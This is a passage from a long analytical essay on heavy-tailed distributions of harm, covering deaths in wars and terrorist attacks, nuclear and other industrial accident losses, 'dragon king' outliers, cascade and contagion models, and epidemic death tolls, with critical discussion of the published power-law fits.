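Deaths in terrorist attacks are also heavy-tailed, though less so than deaths in wars. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. Of the 9,101 attacks that killed anyone, 547 killed at least 12 people, and those fit a power law with an alpha of 1.38 (a density exponent of 2.38). Because alpha is above 1, this power law has a finite mean, unlike the one for wars.

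The deadliest entry is the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths. Among 547 attacks of that kind, this power law gives an expected number of about 0.3 that are at least as deadly, so one is not very surprising. Clauset and colleagues found power laws for different types of weapon and for richer and poorer target countries, with somewhat different exponents. They also rejected a lognormal distribution, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman later could not reject it.

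In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) studied single events within wars, such as a battle or a suicide bombing. They fitted a separate power law to each of 273 armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and each of 60 terrorist groups. For the conflicts, the typical alpha was 1.5, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.6 and 3.0 (again after subtracting 1).

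They then tested whether they could use some conflicts to predict the pattern in others. They took the middle 95% of the exponents from a random third of the conflicts. For each remaining conflict, they used this range to predict the ratio of the number of events above one size to the number above twice that size. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median success rate was above 80% for events of 10 and 20 deaths. The predictions were fairly loose, with a typical range of 1.4 to 8.6 for the ratio. When they used lognormals instead, the predictions were less precise and were right barely more often.

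This is good evidence for the power law over the lognormal, but only for small events. The comparison used the ratio of events with at least 10 deaths to events with at least 15, and a curve that predicts this ratio well can still be badly wrong about events that kill 10,000. Spagat and colleagues warn that conflicts with only small events so far could still produce very large ones. In 50 of the 273 conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people. The warning is plausible, but it relies on curves fitted to other conflicts, and the predictions were less successful for the largest events.

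*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simulation that alphas around 1.5 within wars can produce an alpha of about 0.5 across wars. The simulation created 1,000 artificial wars, each with an alpha drawn from a normal distribution (mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.5) and a number of events drawn from a lognormal distribution. When the researchers added up the deaths in each war and fitted a power law to samples of 100 totals, alpha was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, as in the real data. About one artificial war in six has an alpha below 1, and those that also have many events have enormous death totals.

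The average number of deaths per event can be finite when deaths are grouped by battle but infinite when the same deaths are grouped by war, if there is no upper limit on a war's death toll. Inconsistent grouping also distorts tests of whether a power law fits the data. In a database covering Angola's civil war, 36% of the entries combine several incidents. Removing them raised the p-value for a power law from 0.14 to 0.81.

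### How wars become large

A war can kill many people because it starts with intense fighting, lasts long or escalates. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. It treats each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by some factor. If a war kills 500 people in its first year and the factor is 10 twice in a row, it kills 50,000 in its third. Most factors are close to 1, but in any year there is about a 10% chance that deaths roughly double and a 1% chance that they rise tenfold or more.

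Simulated wars without escalation never grew as large as the largest interstate wars, but simulations with escalation matched the historical sizes well. The match is partly due to tuning, because the group had too few interstate wars to build a model from and instead multiplied first-year deaths from civil wars by 20.

Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, its deaths tend to fall the next year, and this tendency gets stronger as the war gets bigger. The group found no such tendency in interstate wars, and argues that this is why interstate wars follow Richardson's power law and civil wars don't. This explanation is reasonable, since states can usually tax, conscript and bring in allies to a greater extent than rebels can. But the interstate evidence consists of 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars, and a tendency that appears only in very large wars could easily be missing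 from such a small sample.

### The dispute over the decline of war

Critics question both whether war sizes follow a power law and whether their distribution has stayed the same. In a direct comparison, a lognormal fits the Correlates of War data about as well as a power law, and a more flexible curve, the generalised gamma, fits the full list of wars better.

The test for change is also weak, because only about 17 wars since 1945 exceed the cut-off. The standard error of alpha is therefore about 0.13, and the test could easily miss a rise from 0.53 to 0.8. Yet such a rise would make a war above the cut-off eight times less likely to become as deadly as the Second World War.

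Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, searched for the date that best divides the 51 wars above Clauset's cut-off into two periods, and found February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. Alpha is 0.45 before that date and 0.93 after it, which would cut the chance that a war above the cut-off reaches the size of the Second World War from about one in 33 to one in 1,300. The difference has a p-value of 0.007 if the date is treated as fixed in advance, but the search chose the date with the sharpest contrast. A test designed for an unknown date gave a p-value of 0.06. Only 14 wars come after the break, so the later alpha is very uncertain.

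Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the turning point could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

Fagan and colleagues allowed for several breaks and did not assume a power law. In the Correlates of War data, this time including civil and colonial wars, they found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. In a second data set, adjusted for world population, the clearest break was in 1994. When they tested their method on artificial data with no breaks, they still found at least one about 45% of the time, even using the more cautious of their two criteria, so they had most confidence in breaks that appeared under both. The two breaks around the world wars show that the period between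 them was exceptional, but not that the years since have been more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

The register is a poor basis for that comparison because its list of interstate wars includes early wars only if France or Britain recognised both sides as states, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Spagat and his colleagues instead used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars between regular armies.

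Up to 1950, these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did, which is very unlikely to be chance. The drop is smaller for wars above the median of 4,178 battle deaths, of which about 40 were expected and 28 began. There is no drop for the very largest wars, those with more than 100,000 battle deaths. Ten of them began from 1800 to 1950 and four from 1951 to 2011, which is about one every 15 years in both periods.

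Spagat and colleagues stress that, with so few large wars, their tests would often miss a real decline. They find much stronger evidence of a decline when they divide deaths by world population. In contrast, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found no evidence of a decline in unadjusted war sizes. Clauset objects to adjusting for population because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen.

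Conventional wars have very probably become rarer since 1950. We don't know whether the tail has become thinner, and the tail affects total deaths more than the frequency of wars does. If alpha is near 0.5, preventing half of the small wars would save few lives compared with preventing one world war.

### From recorded wars to human extinction

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline in war. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he estimated that if wars continue at 50 per century, there is a 13% chance that a war within 100 years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

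Stephen Clare's estimate of extinction risk, which Grilo criticised, extends Braumoeller's curve much further. It implies that any single war has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. With a new war every two years, the risk by 2100 is just over 1%. Extending Clauset's fit in the same way gives a similar risk of about 1.7% per century.

These estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of curve, and the data on 51 wars are not enough to tell which curve is right. If the sizes above Clauset's cut-off follow the upper half of a lognormal instead, with the same spread of logarithms as the power law, the chance of a war like the Second World War is about 10% per century, compared with 37% under the power law with alpha at exactly 0.53. The chance of a war that kills eight billion people falls much further, from 1.7% per century to about one in 200,000.

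Because the data are so little help, the debate has turned to what could stop a war from growing. One objection to Clare's estimate is that a war would probably end long before killing everyone, since few people would be left to fight once 90% were dead. Very large wars may also become too complex to manage. But battle deaths exclude civilians, who have historically died in roughly equal numbers, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer than eight billion battle deaths. Clare also sees no technical reason why nuclear or biological weapons couldn't cause extinction.

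The escalation study gives Clare some support because it found no brake on escalation in interstate wars. But eight billion deaths would be about 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, and the yearly figures the group checked for a brake begin in 1946, so they exclude that war. Grilo's own estimates vary enormously with the number of years they include. The 1% estimate is therefore too high to treat as a finding, but the war record doesn't justify Grilo's lowest estimates either. A better estimate would require studying what the weapons can do and how likely governments are to use them.

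### Weapons, politics and natural disasters

Weapons affect how many people a war can kill, but governments and armed groups decide whether to fight and when to stop. So it is unclear whether deaths in war count as harm from technology.

A heavy tail is not evidence that they do, because natural disasters have heavy tails too. Clauset notes that power laws describe the sizes of many earthquakes, floods and forest fires. For earthquakes, each step up in magnitude is about ten times as rare and releases about 32 times as much energy, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.67 for energy. That is close to the figure for war deaths, though earthquakes and wars have different causes. The comparison is loose because it sets energy against deaths, and an earthquake's death toll also depends on where people live and how well they build.

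Wars could kill a large share of humanity without modern weapons, as the toll of China's Three Kingdoms period shows. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps tens of millions, but Spagat and colleagues note that Project Mars attributes only about 100,000 of those deaths to combat.

Weapons advanced from muskets to hydrogen bombs over the period that Clauset studied, so wars should have grown larger if weapons were the main influence on their size. Clauset calls the apparent stability of war "a profound mystery". It may be partly because 95 wars are too few to reveal a change, and partly because some technologies reduce deaths. Better military medicine, for example, saves people who would otherwise have died of their injuries. In every war the United States fought before the Second World War, disease killed more of its military personnel than the enemy did.

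Nuclear weapons may have made wars rarer by making leaders more cautious, while also making the worst possible war much deadlier. Spagat and colleagues draw on historians who see the Korean War as the moment when the great powers learned to keep their wars limited. The drop in the number of wars would be visible in the record of past wars, but the higher possible death toll would not be visible until a war that deadly happened.

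War data are better evidence about how conflicts grow than about how much harm a technology does. To attribute a share of a war's deaths to aircraft or radio, a researcher would need to know how many people would have died if the armies had fought without that technology, or whether the armies would have fought at all. None of the war registers contains that information.

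## Losses from nuclear and other industrial accidents

Industrial accidents are easier to attribute to a technology than war deaths, which depend on governments as much as on weapons. Nuclear power is the most useful case because engineers calculated how often reactors would fail long before many had failed, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

### Predicted and actual nuclear losses

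Engineers make these predictions using probabilistic safety assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens as each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each chain of events. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the main cooling system then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in 50. That chain would damage the reactor core once in five million years. Adding the frequencies of all the chains that damage the core gives the core damage frequency, usually stated per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

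*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018), which first appeared in 2013, compares the predictions of nuclear safety assessments with the accident record. Typical assessments put the core damage frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher frequency implies only about one accident with core damage. There had been three to five, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima in Japan count once or three times. For large releases of radioactive material, the expected number was about 0.1 and the actual number was two to four.

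Sornette and colleagues accept that these counts are too small to support firm conclusions, so they turned to financial losses. They used data from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who had collected 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses from these events fit a power law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. A loss curve from a 1970s American safety study falls off much faster, and losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as that curve implied.

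The hundredfold gap is weaker evidence against modern assessments than it looks, because the curve is old and describes American power reactors, while Sovacool's list also covers Soviet reactors and fuel plants. Most assessments also consider only one reactor at a time and only unintentional failures, and many leave out earthquakes and floods. Specialists therefore argue that the method is sound and that critics are comparing a partial estimate with the whole accident record. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify treating the result as the total risk.

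*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reached a more favourable result by estimating core damage frequency from near misses. It adds up the probability that each near miss would have ended in core damage, then divides the total by the number of reactor-years. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give a frequency of one per 10,000 reactor-years. For American reactors, the estimate fell about a hundredfold after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and it now roughly matches the assessments.

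The agreement is partly circular, because the probability attached to each near miss comes from the same kind of assessment. The American regulator's models had also failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. The agreement is worst for shocks from outside the plant. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is about 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the events caused by the 2011 tsunami, and 13.5 with them. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. Assessments are probably about right for accidents that start inside the plant at American-style reactors, and much less reliable for natural disasters.

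### Rarer accidents with a heavier tail

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette enlarged the list to 174 events and added $6 million to an event's cost for each death. They analysed losses above $20 million (in 2013 dollars) because smaller ones often go unreported.

The number of such events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then levelled off at two or three per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. The distribution of loss sizes changed earlier, soon after Three Mile Island. Before 1980 the median loss was $283 million, and the frequency of large losses fell roughly exponentially with size. From 1980 the median was only $77 million, but the tail followed a power law with an alpha of about 0.55. The difference between the two periods has a p-value of 0.015.

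With an alpha of 0.55, the power-law formula implies that half of all events above $20 million cost less than about $71 million, while one in 143 costs at least as much as Fukushima's $166 billion. The mean is infinite unless there is a ceiling on losses. Wheatley and colleagues put the expected loss at about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the worst possible accident. The expected loss rises to $5.4 billion a year if the ceiling is ten times higher, and to $20 billion if it is a hundred times higher.

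The nuclear data show how a safety programme can succeed by most ordinary measures and still leave most of the risk in place. After Three Mile Island, operators got control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. These may help stop a fault from becoming a moderate accident but do little against a tsunami that floods several reactors at once. With a tail exponent (alpha) of 0.55 and losses capped at Fukushima's, preventing every accident that costs less than $1 billion would eliminate nearly nine events in ten but reduce the expected loss by only about 8%. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, conclude that the industry has to make major accidents virtually impossible.

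Newer designs may continue the pattern. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector* (2020) includes a forecast that the European Pressurised Reactor, a large modern type, will have a significantly lower expected risk than existing plants. Its worst accident could be substantially worse than theirs, however, presumably because a bigger reactor contains more radioactive material.

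The heavier tail means that an event costing more than $20 million is more likely to be enormous, not that enormous events have become more common per reactor. Of the 15 costliest events in the 2015 list, 11 happened before 1980, when there were far fewer reactors. The three costliest, all above $10 billion, happened later, over about 13,900 reactor-years. At that rate, even if there were 2,500 reactor-years before 1980, we would expect only about half an event of that size, so it isn't surprising that there were none. The data are therefore compatible with a simpler explanation, that moderate accidents became much rarer and the chance of a huge one hardly changed.

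Better reporting might also explain part of the fall in the median, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. It can't explain the heavier tail, since fuller records make a tail look lighter. But the earlier analysis of 99 events found no significant change in the tail's shape over the same decades, so the heavier tail is less certain than the p-value suggests.

### Disputed costs and changing reactors

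A bigger problem is that cost estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, which changes Fukushima's share of the total. The 2015 version put Chernobyl at $32 billion, which made Fukushima about 60% of all recorded losses. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), published by the University of Sussex, lists Chernobyl at $259 billion. In the journal version of the study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events. On these figures, Fukushima's share is about a third.

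Raising Chernobyl's cost eightfold lowers the estimated tail exponent, alpha, only from 0.55 to about 0.54. The concentration of losses in a few events is also robust. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) uses 216 events, and the ten costliest account for about 94% of the total loss.

Part of the group then replaced the database with a new collection of about 900 events, which they describe as much higher in quality than Sovacool's (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*). A further version, *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, has 1,250 events. Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island still make up about 80% of the costs. The new accounts also include the cost of safety equipment that other plants had to install after an accident. This raises the cost of Three Mile Island from $11 billion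 in the Sussex list to between $110 billion and $225 billion. It also adds a loss of $32 billion to $54 billion for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks.

Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry both happened before 1980. Excluding retrofits to other reactors, Three Mile Island cost $10 billion to $25 billion and Browns Ferry only a few billion. With retrofits included, the tail before 1980 no longer looks light, and the contrast with the later period is much weaker. Retrofits could reasonably be left out, since they made other reactors safer and so weren't purely a loss. The record as a whole has a heavy tail either way.

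Some nuclear experts object to any such statistics because reactors change after each accident, so no two accidents happen to the same technology. The Windscale fire in Britain in 1957 led to multiple barriers against radioactive releases, and since Fukushima, designers have been moving towards cooling that works without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' clients also learn from their mistakes, yet insurers still find stable patterns. They also found no difference between losses in the 1980s and later ones (p = 0.98), though with 59 events the test could reliably detect only a large change. The 2016 paper on 216 events estimates a 50% chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 60 to 150 years. The forecasts leave out any improvements made since Fukushima, so this estimate is best read as applying to the fleet without them.

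As with wars, the estimated chance of an extreme loss depends on the choice of curve. Over the whole period, a single power law fits the losses above $20 million poorly. A lognormal fits well, and so does a pair of power laws joined at $800 million, with an alpha of 0.87 above the join. Under the lognormal, a loss ten times as large as Fukushima would make up about one event in 13,000. That share rises to one in 3,300 under the joined power laws and one in 500 under the power law for the years since 1980.

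### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a co-author of all these studies, uses the term "dragon king" for an event too large even for the power law that fits the smaller ones. He proposes that a different process produces such events, such as a runaway cascade of failures. His standard example is Paris, which is much bigger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities.

If some extreme accidents are "dragon kings", produced by a different process from ordinary accidents, then extending a power law from ordinary accidents underestimates the worst ones. That separate process might also give warning signs, whereas under a pure power law a disaster starts like any small accident and keeps growing.

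*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares several tests for outliers. One uses the gaps between the logarithms of the largest losses. It multiplies the gap between the largest and second largest by 1, the next gap by 2, the next by 3, and so on. If all the losses come from one power law, each of these weighted gaps has the same average, 1/alpha. Dragon kings would make the top few gaps wider than expected.

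In the 2015 loss data, the costliest events since 1980 were Fukushima ($166 billion), Chernobyl ($32 billion), a sodium leak at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan ($15.5 billion), and problems at Browns Ferry in 1985 ($2.1 billion). The weighted gap for each event is its rank times the natural log of its loss divided by the next-largest loss. The first three weighted gaps are 1.64, 1.45 and 5.98, which average about 3.0. The other losses have a power-law exponent (alpha) of 0.61, so their gaps average 1.64. The average for the top three is about 1.8 times as large. If all the losses followed a single power law, a ratio this high would occur about 10% of the time, in line with the p-values of 0.09 to 0.11 that Wheatley and colleagues report.

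That is weak evidence, and most of it comes from the gap between Monju, which is not usually considered a nuclear catastrophe, and the next most costly accident. If only Fukushima and Chernobyl are tested as outliers, their weighted gaps are no wider than average. Raising Chernobyl's estimated cost to $259 billion and testing all three again lowers the p-value to about 0.04. The result depends too much on one disputed cost to be a secure basis for a separate class of disasters.

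The evidence from radiation is stronger. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union score between 7.3 and 8.0 on a logarithmic scale of radioactive release, while the next largest release scores 5.2. The gap test has little power here because the four scores are close together, so Wheatley and Sornette tested whether adding a separate cluster to the power law improved the fit. The p-value is 0.01 for the 15 largest releases and 0.06 for the 20 largest.

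Two of the four are questionable, though. Kyshtym was part of a weapons programme, and the group's later database excludes weapons sites from its count of core damage accidents. Three Mile Island scores 7.9, almost as much as Chernobyl, but Sornette and colleagues had excluded it from their count of large releases because it released little radioactive gas and iodine.

The tests also give too many false alarms when the assumed curve is slightly wrong. In simulations with 30 observations and no outliers, a true tail somewhat heavier than the assumed one raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 10% to between 30% and 50%. A direct check of the assumed curve failed to detect the mistake about half the time.

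The dispute affects the estimated size of a rare loss more than the estimated frequency of a Fukushima-sized one. Using a rate of three events per 1,000 reactor-years, Wheatley and colleagues calculate that the annual chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's is 0.8% with the ordinary power law and 1.3% with a heavier tail above $1.1 billion. The loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year rises from $116 billion to $332 billion with the heavier tail.

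### Counting deaths instead of dollars

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland keeps a database of severe energy accidents, those that kill at least five people. A table from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the database's figures for 1970 to 2008. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 351 oil accidents killed 19,376 people, an average of 55 each, and 12 hydropower accidents killed 30,007, an average of about 2,500 each. Chernobyl, the only nuclear accident in the table, is listed with 31 deaths, and later cancer deaths are treated separately.

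Chernobyl caused fewer immediate deaths than the average oil accident in that list, although it was probably one of the two costliest industrial accidents in history. Including cancer deaths could change that comparison, but estimates of them depend on how much harm very low doses of radiation do.

Most of the hydropower deaths come from one disaster. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in China's Henan province. A common official figure is 26,000 drowned, which would be 87% of the hydropower total, and estimates that include deaths from the disease and hunger that followed are several times higher. For OECD countries, the table lists just one severe hydropower accident, with 14 deaths. Dams look almost harmless in the OECD record but rank as the deadliest energy source per accident in the world record, mainly because of dams built in China in the 1950s.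 An engineer in Switzerland can't determine from the data which record to use.

Comparisons between energy sources also often mix different kinds of evidence. Burgherr (2005) plots F-N curves, which show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The curves for coal, oil, gas and hydropower show immediate deaths in past accidents, while the nuclear curve shows delayed deaths predicted by a safety assessment of a single Swiss plant. The graph makes nuclear power look too safe by comparison if such assessments underestimate the worst accidents, or too dangerous if they overestimate the effects of low doses of radiation.

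Accidents also cause only part of the harm. *Comparative assessment of severe accident risks in the coal, oil and natural gas chains* (Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg, 2012) found the highest accident death rates for coal and the lowest for natural gas. But coal probably kills far more people through air pollution than through accidents. Wheatley and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of seven million deaths a year from fine-particle air pollution, of which coal is a leading source. No single event causes those deaths, so a study of accident tails leaves them out.

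The financial loss recorded for an accident can be small even when it kills thousands of people. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, in the chemical industry's worst accident. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide, the American parent company, settled for $470 million. At $6 million per death, the value used in the nuclear loss data, the confirmed deaths alone would count as about $23 billion. In 2007, an earthquake shut down Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant without causing an accident, at a cost that Wheatley and colleagues estimate at $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion. A dataset that used the settlement as Bhopal's loss would rank Bhopal far below this shutdown.

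### Accidents with a natural limit

As with nuclear accidents, a few oil spills cause most of the harm. Resources' *Managing the Risks of Deepwater Drilling* attributes the vast majority of spill damage to catastrophic spills. In a thesis on spills worldwide, Michaux (2011) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to spill sizes, separating spills from ships, from pipelines and storage sites, and from drilling platforms.

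Separating tanker spills from well spills makes sense because their physical limits differ. A tanker can't spill more than it carries, but a well can keep flowing until someone plugs it. Plugging the well took 87 days after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The damage also depends on the coastline and fisheries affected, so a tight limit on volume doesn't give an equally tight limit on cost.

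Air crashes have a much lower maximum death toll. The largest airliner, the Airbus A380, can carry at most 853 passengers, and the deadliest accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. That is only a few times the toll of a crash of an ordinary full airliner, whereas Fukushima cost more than 2,000 times the median nuclear loss. Regulators could have estimated the limit from the number of seats before any crash happened. An average of past death tolls is therefore fairly reliable for aviation, but not for dams.

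The limit applies only to deaths on board, not to deaths on the ground or financial losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed far more people, mostly inside buildings. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Every aircraft of that type had the same faulty system, so regulators grounded them all, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Whether aviation has a heavy tail depends on whether one counts deaths per crash or the cost of a design flaw.

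The table lists the nuclear fits alongside the fit for interstate wars. The radiation study fits its curve to a base-10 logarithm, so its published value of 0.72 corresponds to an alpha of 0.31.

| Dataset | Unit | Events | Alpha | Best rival distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear events, 1952–2009 (Sornette and colleagues) | Dollars | 99 | 0.7 | None compared |
| Nuclear losses above $20 million, whole period (Wheatley and colleagues) | Dollars | 100 | 0.43 | Lognormal or two joined power laws, both better |
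| The same, before 1980 | Dollars | 44 | None fitted | Exponential tail |
| The same, from 1980 | Dollars | 59 | 0.55 | Heavier power law above $1.1 billion |
| Largest radioactive releases | Terabecquerels | 15 | 0.31, with the top four set aside | Power law plus a separate cluster |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003, for comparison | Battle deaths | 51 | 0.53 | Lognormal, about as good |

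## Why some harms have heavy tails: cascades, contagion and shared systems

All the estimates so far rely on a record of past events, which a new technology doesn't have. But if we know what makes a tail heavy, we can look for those causes in a technology before it causes serious harm. The best understood causes are failures that trigger further failures, harm that spreads from one victim to the next, and many people depending on the same system.

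### Cascades

Sornette and colleagues supplement their nuclear loss data with a simple model of an accident that gets worse in steps. Each failure has probability q of leading to another, which does k times as much damage as the one before.

The chance that the cascade lasts at least n steps is q^n, so long cascades are exponentially rare. But if k is above 1, the damage grows exponentially too, roughly as k^n. Damage of x times the initial amount therefore takes about ln(x)/ln(k) steps, and the chance of getting that far is roughly proportional to

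q^(ln x / ln k) = x^(−alpha), with alpha = −ln(q)/ln(k)

This is a power law, even though the number of steps has a light tail. If k is 1, every step adds the same damage and the tail is exponential. If k is below 1, each step adds less than the one before, so the total damage has a ceiling. With k at 0.9, for example, the later failures can add at most nine times the initial damage, however many there are.

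Suppose half of all failures lead to another (q = 0.5). If each failure does twice as much damage as the one before (k = 2), alpha is 1, and if each does four times as much (k = 4), alpha is 0.5. In general, alpha is below 1 whenever q times k is more than 1.

Small changes in q and k can change alpha a lot. To match the loss curve from the 1970s safety study, Sornette's group needed a q of 0.90 and a k of 1.05, which give an alpha of about 2.2. To match the actual losses, they needed a q of 0.95 and a k of 1.10, which give an alpha of about 0.54. With the first pair, one initial failure in 4,600 leads to a cascade that adds at least 1,000 times the initial damage. With the second pair, one in 12 does. The chance of adding at least a million times the initial damage is one in 13 billion with the first pair and one in 470 with the second.

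Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance that the cascade stops at any given step, so the error is larger than it sounds when Sornette's group describes it as an underestimate of just 5% in each number.

The steps are not literal safety barriers, because with the second pair of values it takes 48 steps to add 1,000 times the initial damage, and no reactor has 48 barriers. Merging every ten steps into one, with a 60% chance of continuing and 2.6 times the damage of the previous step, gives the same alpha. The fit also doesn't show that cascades caused the losses, since the group chose q and k to reproduce them. The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure.

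Real steps also vary in how much damage they add. Alpha is then the number for which q times the average of k^alpha equals 1. (The paper omits q from this condition, which would contradict its formula for equal steps.) With q at 0.8 and every k at 1.1, alpha is 2.3. If half the steps have a k of 0.7 and half have 1.5, the average k is still 1.1, but alpha falls to 1.6. An estimate based only on the average k would therefore understate how heavy the tail is.

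### Contagion

The size of an outbreak depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) describes the simplest model, in which infected people infect others independently and never run out of people to infect. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have an exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or grows without limit. The sizes follow a power law, with an alpha of 0.5, only when R is exactly 1.

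We can see why by going through the infected people one at a time and counting those still to be dealt with. Each person lowers the count by one and raises it by the number of people they infected. When R is 1, these changes balance on average, so the count moves up and down like a gambler's money in a fair game. The outbreak ends when the count reaches zero, and the chance that this hasn't happened after n people is proportional to 1/√n.

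When each infected person infects 0.9 others on average (R = 0.9), about one outbreak in 100,000 reaches 1,000 cases. When R is 1, about one in 40 does. When R is 1.1, about 18% of outbreaks keep growing, and the rest die out. These figures assume that the number of people each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent chance events.

Most diseases are unlikely to have an R of exactly 1 by chance, but Corral suggests that people's reactions push it there. A growing epidemic frightens people into taking precautions, which lower R until the epidemic stops growing. Corral admits that this account is highly idealised. A few people also infect far more others than average, which can raise alpha above 0.5.

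A power law can also arise without R being near 1. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a light tail while its death toll has a power-law tail. Suppose deaths grow exponentially for t weeks, and the weekly growth rate varies between epidemics, exponentially distributed with mean g. Then the chance that deaths have multiplied by more than x is x^(−1/(gt)), so alpha is 1/(gt). If g is 10% a week, alpha is 2 after five weeks, 1 after ten and 0.5 after twenty.

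This has the same structure as the cascade model. Both put a light-tailed quantity, either the number of steps or the growth rate, in an exponent, and the result has a heavy tail. In Taleb's version, the tail also gets heavier the longer growth continues unchecked.

### Deaths in past epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, or an alpha of 0.62. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a range of two standard errors either side puts alpha between 0.38 and 1.7. That range includes values above 1, for which the mean is finite even without a ceiling on deaths. With the world population as the ceiling, as in their study of war, the estimated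 mean for these large epidemics is 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the data.

Corral reanalysed the same list and found that a lognormal fits all 72 epidemics well. Alpha does not stabilise as the cut-off rises, going from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and passing 1 at the highest cut-offs, as expected for a lognormal. A power law fits the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but samples simulated from a lognormal usually also contain a range that a power law fits adequately.

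The list is also very incomplete. It has only one epidemic that began between 736 and 1484, the Black Death, and it omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of missing records by deleting epidemics at random, but as Corral says, random deletion can't correct for a list that already favours large epidemics.

Epidemics are nearly as alarming if their death tolls follow a lognormal distribution instead of a power law. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's lognormal gives an expected final toll of about 109 million. The epidemics in the list that killed at least a million people killed about 21 million on average.

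*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have a known death toll and duration. It reports an alpha of 0.71 for intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world population. This is close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, but it describes a different quantity. The plague pandemic of 1855 to 1960 killed about 18.5 million people, making it one of the largest in Cirillo and Taleb's list, but that is only about 176,000 deaths a year. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed more than ten million a year.

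Marani and colleagues prefer intensity partly because it has no fixed upper limit, so they don't have to choose one. But calculating the expected number of deaths still requires an upper limit, along with an estimate of how long epidemics last.

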